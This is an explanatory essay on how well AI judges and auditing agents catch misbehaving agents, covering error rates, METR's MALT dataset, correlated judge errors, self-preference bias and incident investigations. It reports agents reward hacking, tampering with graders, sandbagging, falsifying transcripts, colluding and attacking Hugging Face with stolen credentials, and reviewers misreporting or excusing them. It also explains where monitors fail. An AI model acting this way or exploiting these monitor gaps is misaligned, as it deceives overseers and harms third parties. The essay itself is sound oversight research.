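The rates also depend on the rest of the set-up. With the same cut-off score, one model wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless cases and another 35.3%. When the researchers removed the target's reasoning from the transcripts, one judge improved and another got worse. They also trained a small model to detect reward hacking in multiple-choice answers. It became almost perfect at this but did no better than chance on free-form answers.

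Training can change an auditing agent's false-positive rate too. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that an auditor rewarded for concerning results learned to manufacture them. To keep false positives low, the training had to include targets with no planted behaviour.

People who use the correction sometimes acknowledge that it assumes the judge's error rates carry over to new data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On hand-labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, although the hand-labelled set had none of those. It calls the assumption "plausible but untested". Three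 mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from under 1% to about 9%, and the study rightly includes this uncertainty in its margins of error.

An evaluator can avoid relying on an old false-positive rate by checking a random sample of the new flags by hand. In the example, a person who read 300 of the 5,930 flagged transcripts would find about 50 real cases, enough to estimate the base rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point if the assumed detection rate is correct. The evaluator still needs a separate estimate of the detection rate. CAISI checked only its reviewer's flags, so it could give only lower bounds.

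### MALT

To measure a detection rate, researchers need many real cases. In October 2025, METR (2025) released MALT, the Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, because it had begun using judge models in its evaluations and had no reliable labels to test them against. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. The rest are probably harmless, but METR expects about 6% of their labels to be wrong. That error rate is higher than the 5% false-positive rate it wanted to measure, so METR tested its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

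METR looked for reward hacking in its existing records by investigating anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using models to sort transcripts. People then confirmed each case. This produced 103 natural examples of agents bypassing or ignoring the limits of a task. METR obtained its examples of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, in a very different way. When it looked for natural sandbagging, it found only ambiguous cases, such as agents giving up early.

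METR therefore told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag by sabotaging tasks, refusing certain kinds of work or otherwise underperforming, without getting caught in its code or answers. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model remove those mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

The judges read each transcript in sections, with the opening messages repeated for context, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. A common measure of such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

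Someone has to choose a cut-off score for flagging a case. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. METR chose a false-positive rate of 5% because it estimated that its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Some of the misses were obvious to a person. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster tampered with the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not been "mocking timers". The judges also gave few intermediate scores, so a score often couldn't show a judge's uncertainty.

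The detection rates may be too high. METR found its natural examples through searches, so the dataset omits any trick the searches missed, and judges may also miss those tricks. The sandbagging examples are often blatant, and in many, the model plainly states its intent in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, the judges became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but remained about equally good at detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code. A model that deliberately underperformed without writing about it might look just like a weaker model. METR says that transcript monitoring probably shouldn't be relied on to catch sandbagging.

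With around 100 cases, the numbers are also imprecise. A measured detection rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 92%. MALT also can't be used to estimate a base rate, because METR chose which transcripts to include.

### The same test with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They did so because of METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Hall and Thompson's judges were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used in the original test, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

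At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% on sandbagging. All the judges caught one case in which OpenAI's o3, while building a system to solve programming problems, noticed that the grader used some of the same code and changed that code so that every answer would pass. The judges missed some subtler cases.

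GPT-5 was also METR's best judge, so its detection rate for reward hacking seems to have risen from 87% to 98% without a change of model. Hall and Thompson used nearly the same prompt as METR, but they may have used different transcripts, since METR had released only about two thirds of MALT. In the example, raising the detection rate from 87% to 98% would only increase the share of flags that are correct from 15% to 17%, but it would reduce the number of missed cases from 130 to 20.

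The result for sandbagging is about the same as METR's, even with models a year newer. This may be because some of the cases leave little evidence in the transcript, in which case a better judge won't help much. The cases are still the ones METR produced by instructing models to underperform, so the 80% doesn't estimate how often a judge would catch a model that underperformed without being told to.

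Hall and Thompson added a second dataset made up entirely of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. MALT comes from test tasks, and a judge that detects cheating on a programming test may not detect an agent exceeding its authority in someone's business. Overall, they found that judges detect a variety of bad behaviour fairly well, but catching every real problem means sorting through many more false alarms. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the flags would be correct. That is a higher share than in the example above, but any such ratio depends on an assumed base rate.

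Two of the models that Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An evaluator can't assume that the most capable model will agree to classify transcripts. If a model refuses only some transcripts, this can also distort the error rates, because the refused transcripts may well be the most alarming ones. Software that records a refusal as "no flag" would turn those transcripts into missed cases.

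### Judging a task from a screenshot

Judge models also decide whether an agent has completed its task, so their mistakes directly affect the agent's score. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) studied this for computer-use agents, which operate desktop software by clicking and typing. Five vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, each received the task instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, then judged whether the task was done and rated their confidence. The study compared these judgments with the official results of three benchmarks.

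| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The drop in accuracy of 14 to 20 points between the Mac and Windows benchmarks is more likely to remain relevant, because it affected all five models. An evaluator who had measured GPT-4o's accuracy only on the Mac tasks would have expected 9% of its verdicts on the Windows tasks to be wrong, but 29% were. Part of the problem is that one screenshot may not show whether the agent succeeded, for example when the task changes a setting that isn't visible on the final screen.

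A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes raise or lower an agent's score. The score will be too high if the judge accepts failed tasks more often than it rejects successful ones, and too low if the reverse is true. The official results may also contain errors, as Kirgis and colleagues found in the airline tasks of τ-Bench.

Sumyk and Kosovan evaluated the models' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the actual outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score is better, and a judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25. GPT-4o scored between 0.058 and 0.091 on the three benchmarks, and the open models between 0.097 and 0.167.

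GPT-4o's score of 0.091 on the Windows tasks is remarkably good for a judge that was wrong 29% of the time. If its verdict was always the outcome it rated more likely, each wrong verdict had a squared error of at least 0.25. The wrong verdicts then account for at least 0.073 of the score, so its average confidence in them can't have been much above 55%. A person could have found most of the mistakes by checking the cases where the model's confidence was close to 50%. This kind of check would have been much less useful with METR's judges, because their scores were extreme.

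Sumyk and Kosovan also compared the judges' verdicts with each other, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.76 on Mac tasks and 0.66 on Windows tasks, and most pairs that included an open model agreed less. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a task is ambiguous or that the judges need more evidence than a screenshot. Agreement is less informative because two judges can make the same mistake.

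### Which uses can tolerate the errors

An estimate of how common a behaviour is can be accurate even if the judge gets many individual cases wrong, as long as people measure the judge's error rates on similar data and the behaviour isn't too rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. A judge with a false-positive rate of 5% would have flagged about 5% of the sessions even if the agents had done nothing wrong. To support an estimate of 2%, the false-positive rate has to be well below 2%, or people have to check the flags. Two per cent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions, which a small team could read.

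Comparisons between models are somewhat easier. If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the false alarms largely cancel out:

difference in flag rates = (*d* − *f*) × (difference in base rates)

The judge in the example would flag 5.93% of transcripts from a model that misbehaves 1% of the time and 6.86% from one that misbehaves 2% of the time. These flag rates rank the models correctly, but someone who saw only the rates might think the two models behave almost equally well. The comparison fails if one model writes in a style that triggers more false alarms, or hides its misbehaviour better.

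Ranking transcripts for human review is the least demanding use of a judge, because it doesn't require accurate error rates. The judge only has to put real cases near the top more often than chance would, and reviewers can stop when they run out of time. In the example, they would read 5,930 transcripts to find 980 cases, compared with about 98,000 if they chose transcripts at random.

None of this is enough when the aim is to catch every case. A detection rate of 98% leaves 20 of the 1,000 real cases in the example unread, and the 78% that METR measured for sandbagging would leave 220. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them but would also add to the thousands of false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that using the models they could test doesn't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly all bad behaviour.

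The third premise therefore holds best for reward hacking and other behaviour that leaves evidence in the transcript, where people can label enough real cases to measure the errors. It is much weaker for deliberate underperformance, because researchers have no set of natural cases for calculating a detection rate. A target trying to avoid detection would also choose the methods its judge is worst at recognising, so its misbehaviour could go undetected far more often than any average rate suggests.

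## When several agents make the same mistake

Adding reviewers catches more of the real cases only if the reviewers don't all miss the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the real cases, and a case counts as caught if any of them flags it. Together they miss only 0.8% of cases (0.2³) if their errors are independent, but they still miss 20% if they all miss the same cases.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one real case in ten leaves so little trace in the transcript that every reviewer misses it, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% of cases overall. Three together miss 10.1%, and a thousand would miss 10%.

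Independent errors also produce more false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, together they flag 14.3% when their errors are independent and only 5% when they all flag the same ones. Independent reviewers therefore catch more of the behaviour being tested for but also give people more false alarms to check, which matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare.

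### Nine judges and two votes

The correlation *r* measures how far reviewers' errors overlap. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. For *n* reviewers with an average correlation of *r*,

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If *n* measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent measurements has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which here is about 2.3.

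In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli compared which items each judge got wrong, and repeated this on three other tests.

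| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On three of the four tests, an evaluator would have done better to use the best judge alone, but identifying that judge requires labelled data.

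Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items in the main test, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's errors from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Five judges provided about 90% as many effective votes as nine.

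Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous pairs rather than shared mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and judges that share a reasonable minority reading of such a pair count as making the same error. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation. The study also used short classification tasks and fairly old models, so the correlation for long agent transcripts could be higher or lower.

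The effective number of votes can also make a panel look better than it is at catching rare cases. In the example with one invisible case in ten, the correlation between reviewers is 0.44, so nine of them count as two independent votes. Yet the nine together would miss 10% of cases, compared with 4% for two independent reviewers. The formula describes how precise an average is, but a safety reviewer usually cares more about the cases that nobody catches.

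### Reviewers from different companies

Evaluators often try to get independent opinions by using models from different developers. In Kohli's main test, this made little difference. Models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs were all models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation may be because the models had seen the answers to the same questions in training. The study also suggests that they learned from much the same public text and went through similar training on human feedback.

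Even when a second family does reduce the correlation, the benefit may be small. For two reviewers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

share of cases both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share of errors that both miss is 4% + 16% × *r*. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers that share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using two reviewers that each miss 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower the share to 6.8%.

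*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to explain results for 15 open-weight models that judged true and false statements. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' activations, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same company.

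Similarity in how models write may be a better guide to their independence than the company name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. It used a compression program, which saves more space on two texts together when they share patterns. Pairs of models whose answers had less in common gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen this way produced about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable panels. This is a useful gain from a method that takes little compute, but most of the wrong votes remain.

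Evaluators can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. An evaluator could ask two reviewers, in separate prompts, whether an agent stayed within its permissions and whether it exceeded them. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two reviewers that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are as consistent as two reviewers that are right.

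A check that doesn't rely on agents seems more likely to fail on different cases than the agents do. For example, the network monitoring that detected the UK institute's July incident doesn't depend on how convincing an agent's explanation is. Neither does a program that compares a file with its original, though it can only check what someone thought to specify.

### Models that judge their own family

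A judge model can also share tendencies with the model it evaluates, and may therefore accept that model's bad answers. This matters because developers often use their own models in both roles.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the difference slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent favouritism.

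The study doesn't show whose ranking was right, because the doctors' review is incomplete. Judges that favoured their own answers in the rankings didn't always score them generously. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them 2.22 places higher.

Ranking good answers is quite different from deciding whether a model broke a rule. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied a task closer to the second, in which judges decided whether answers met criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass a failing answer if it was its own, although it was 97% accurate overall and made few such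 errors. Taking a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The preference can extend to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges treated the same answers, using four families of open models. Judges from the family that wrote the answers supported them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. The researchers found that simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measured which family wrote better answers. A judge also assigned about twice the probability to each token of text from its own family. When the researchers allowed for this familiarity, the estimated bias shrank by 61%, so judges may partly be favoring text that is easy for them to predict.

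Not every study finds that judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), which uses leading models to grade answers on child safety, found no strong pattern of such leniency. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in a group of judges after allowing for human scores. An older study, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025), found that much of the preference was justified because stronger models did write better answers, but that a harmful part remained when a model's own answer was wrong. An evaluator therefore can't assume either way whether a particular judge has this bias.

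Anthropic tests its own models for this bias. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test checks whether a model rates transcripts differently when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the label has little effect on their ratings, but Ansari and colleagues found the bias in judges that had no labels, and this test could miss bias of that kind.

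Where work appears in a conversation can affect a model's review of it more than a label saying who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for safety or correctness, either in a new conversation or straight after the model had apparently taken the action itself. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own previous step. In one setting, this made them five times more likely to approve code written in response to a malicious hidden instruction. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation did not produce the effect by itself. The bias was strongest when the model really had generated the action, so a developer who tests a reviewer only on other models' work may overestimate how well it will check its own. Starting the review in a new conversation is a simple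 precaution, but it doesn't remove the preference for familiar text.

### Three auditors and 120 verdicts

In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026), however, auditors from three model families agreed completely. The researchers had AI agents try to improve machine-learning models from published scientific research. In a pilot, the agents gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data or writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The researchers then kept the test data out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent do the scoring and an auditing agent read the record of every run.

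The usual auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, and two of the four agents it audited were Claude models. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each audit the same 40 runs. All 120 verdicts were "clean".

Three programs that printed "clean" without reading anything would have agreed just as well. The verdicts would also have been the same if four of the runs had contained subtle cheating that all three auditors missed. We can't calculate the correlation between the auditors' errors from these runs, because there are no known errors to compare. We also can't tell whether the auditors showed favouritism, because there may have been nothing for them to excuse.

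The researchers therefore gave the three auditors the five pilot runs known to contain cheating. Each auditor caught all five, and people who read the 15 reports agreed with them. This shows that the auditors don't approve everything, which makes the 120 verdicts considerably more informative. Still, five catches out of five are compatible with a true detection rate of only about 50%. The 15 reports don't count as 15 independent tests, because a case that is obvious to one auditor is probably obvious to the others.

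The known cases also favoured the auditors, whose instructions listed the same types of cheating that the researchers had found in the pilot. Zhong and colleagues conclude only that the auditors reliably detect "salient" gaming. They say they can't rule out subtler behaviour, such as an agent interpreting the task in whatever way suits it. The clean verdicts are still plausible, because keeping the test data away from the agents had removed the easiest ways to cheat. If the verdicts are right, that separation explains much of the lack of cheating.

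A stronger test would plant cheating at several levels of detection difficulty and count how often all three auditors miss it, which would measure the joint miss rate directly instead of estimating it from correlations. Until someone does this for a given kind of fault, the fourth premise is well supported for obvious cheating, which one good auditor would probably catch alone. It is poorly supported for subtle cheating, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

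### How sound results can add up to a false assessment

Shared errors become more serious when a developer combines many results into one judgement about whether a model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the safety research on the next. It argues that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

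1. The developer needs an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden goal. The estimate has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring.
2. Producing the estimate requires judgements that are hard to supervise, because they have no clear criteria for success and people judge them in systematically flawed ways. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. They have to measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and decide what the results imply.
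3. Agents trained on flawed human judgements will make systematic errors that human reviewers tend not to notice.
4. These errors will probably be harder to find than those in human research. Training favours work that looks right to reviewers, agents make mistakes that people don't expect, and they produce far more material to check. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the target that it is being tested.
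5. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, the uncertainties are correlated. The agents share training data and often weights, the studies share methods and assumptions, and the human reviewers share biases. An assessment that treats the results as independent will be too confident.
6. In most sciences, later failures expose such errors. Here, the failure that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous model.

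The second premise is convincing for scheming but doesn't apply to everything assurance agents do. Whether a model looked up a puzzle's answer online is a fairly clear question, and a person can check the passage. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a task that seems clear, such as automated red teaming, involves many small judgements about what to look for and how to interpret it.

The third and fourth premises have less direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so the figures are evidence that agents often make them, but not that reviewers would miss them. Good evidence of undetected errors is inherently hard to get, although researchers could plant known errors in a body of work and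 count the ones reviewers find.

The fifth premise needs no special assumptions about AI. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 10% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability is then about 2% (0.2 × 10%, plus a negligible amount), roughly 200 times higher. No paper contains a calculation error, and a reviewer who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong.

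### Whether discounting or measuring coverage would help

One reply is that readers will give AI-generated research less weight than human work because they already know it contains errors they can't locate. On this view, the likely result is wasted effort rather than false confidence, since a million AI-generated studies might persuade people no more than a few thousand human ones would.

This is probably right about many individual readers, and it weakens the step from undetected errors to a confident mistake. But discounting each paper doesn't protect a reader who still treats the papers as independent. Suppose a sceptical reader lets each paper reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of only 1.3 instead of 2. Ten papers then reduce the odds by a factor of 14, which seems cautious, but fifty papers, which agents can easily produce, reduce them by a factor of about 500,000. The reader also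 needs to limit the combined weight of papers that share an assumption. The reply is also a problem for supporters of automated testing, because evidence that people rightly discount this heavily may not be enough to justify releasing a model.

Another reply comes from engineers who test physical systems such as self-driving cars. They list the ways situations can vary, record which combinations they have tested, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. They also test the checking software itself and keep looking for kinds of variation they left out. People can then measure whether the tests covered the situations that matter, which is part of the judgement that supposedly can't be supervised.

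A coverage table of the situations tested would improve behavioural audits. A thousand test conversations may provide less evidence than they appear to if nearly all of them involve an office assistant with access to email, and the table would show this. It could also show that several agents, supposedly working independently, had tested the same few situations.

A coverage table doesn't show how much weight to give correlated results taken together, or whether a good score on an honesty test implies honesty elsewhere. It includes only the kinds of variation someone has thought of, and if the same agents draw up the table and write the tests, both may have the same gap. It also records only what the target did under test, so a model that recognises the tests and behaves well in them could pass in every cell.

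## When the reviewing agent is biased or dishonest

A reviewing agent can notice a fault and still misreport it. The fifth premise assumes this doesn't happen. For a judge model that returns a single score, people can compare the scores with their own labels and measure the errors, whatever their cause. But an agent that writes a long report chooses which events to include, what to call them and which to put first, and someone who reads only the report can't easily tell what is missing.

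### Four ways to misreport a run

Suppose a target finds a colleague's password while repairing a website and uses it to open a private database. A reviewing agent then reads the transcript and reports on it. The report could go wrong in four ways.

- *An honest slip.* The reviewer skips part of the transcript and reports that the target opened the database once, when it did so five times.
- *An invented finding.* The reviewer reports that the target also deleted some records, which never happened.
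- *Adopting the target's point of view.* The reviewer gets the events right but describes them as the target did in its own reasoning, as using available credentials to complete the repair.
- *Deliberate deception.* The reviewer recognises that the target had no right to open the database, and leaves this out so that nobody will act on it.

If a report doesn't mention the database, the reviewer may have overlooked the episode, thought it harmless or concealed it. People need evidence from outside the report to tell which happened.

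Invented findings are the easiest to identify, because a person can look for the cited passage and find it missing. Slips tend to show up when a fresh copy of the agent, or a simple program, repeats the count and gets a different answer. Slips should have no consistent motive, but they can still favour the target, because a reviewer that skips part of a transcript will miss misbehaviour more often than it will report misbehaviour that didn't happen.

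An evaluator can test whether a reviewer has adopted the target's point of view by comparing its verdicts on two versions of the transcript. One version includes the target's reasoning, and the other includes only the target's actions and the rules it was supposed to follow. If the reviewer is harsher without the reasoning, the target's justifications were probably influencing the verdict.

Deception is harder to establish because it depends on what the reviewer knew. It would be suspicious if the reviewer correctly called the database access a violation when its answer had no consequences, but said it wasn't one when the answer could get the target shut down. It would also be suspicious if the reviewer made fewer errors when it expected someone to check.

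An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, as Anthropic found when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models. Its first diagnosis, in July 2026, relied on the models' written reasoning. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company later said it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. Its September analysis used better evidence, which researchers gathered by resampling the transcripts (having the model continue again from the same point), questioning the model outside the original situation, and examining its activations.

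Anthropic concluded that one recurring problem was "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Such bias is more systematic than a slip but isn't necessarily a lie. A reviewing agent could likewise disregard or misinterpret evidence against the system it is testing.

### Three investigators and a thousand pages

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They worked together on ways to cheat the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research tried to work out what the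 agents had done and why.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if the average was only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to finish them, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

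The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Much of the analysis consisted of twelve sweeps, in each of which Sol searched for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents for no clear benefit. Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, followed up some of them in the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read some of these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

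An event usually had to pass two rounds of selection by agents before a person saw it. Even then, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis. METR says that in practice the investigators had to defer substantially to the agents.

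The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set contained a little over 90%.

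Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team's understanding of the incident changed greatly once it had the fuller dataset. Some of the early confusion therefore came from missing transcripts rather than from the agents that read the available ones.

### The errors they caught

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. This looks like an honest mistake. Another agent made up several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. A third was given the open-ended task of looking for interesting phenomena. Many of its claims did not hold up when checked, although it did find some real examples of conflict between the agents.

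The investigators also found that an early sweep for deception had missed agents tampering with their own transcripts. When they added a sweep for tampering and followed up the results, they found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total. The first sweep may have missed this partly because it was worded to look for attempts to deceive humans, whereas these agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. But a careful person who came across falsified records would probably have mentioned them anyway.

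Falsified records are a separate problem from an unfaithful reviewer, because an agent that accurately summarises a false transcript will still produce a false report. The investigators found some falsifications, which were small experiments and easy to spot. They also looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out.

The most revealing error concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analysis agent's account of the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR considered it substantially misleading. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first account may have *overstated* the concern because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was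 the message board where the other agents were planning the attack.

METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators worry that this made the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent than they were, or made their work look more impressive and better coordinated. Both distortions could arise when an agent presents its plan as justified and clever, but the first makes the incident look less dangerous and the second more so. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that everything was somewhat worse than the analysis agents reported.

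A mild interpretation can also be correct. In another transcript, an agent considered an alternative method that would be "less suspicious". METR lists this among its strongest examples of apparent attempts to evade detection. An analysis agent objected that the surrounding text was about software rejecting malicious-looking content, so the remark might not have referred to a person. Someone has to read the surrounding transcript to decide which interpretation is right, but the investigators used agents because they did not have time to do much of this reading.

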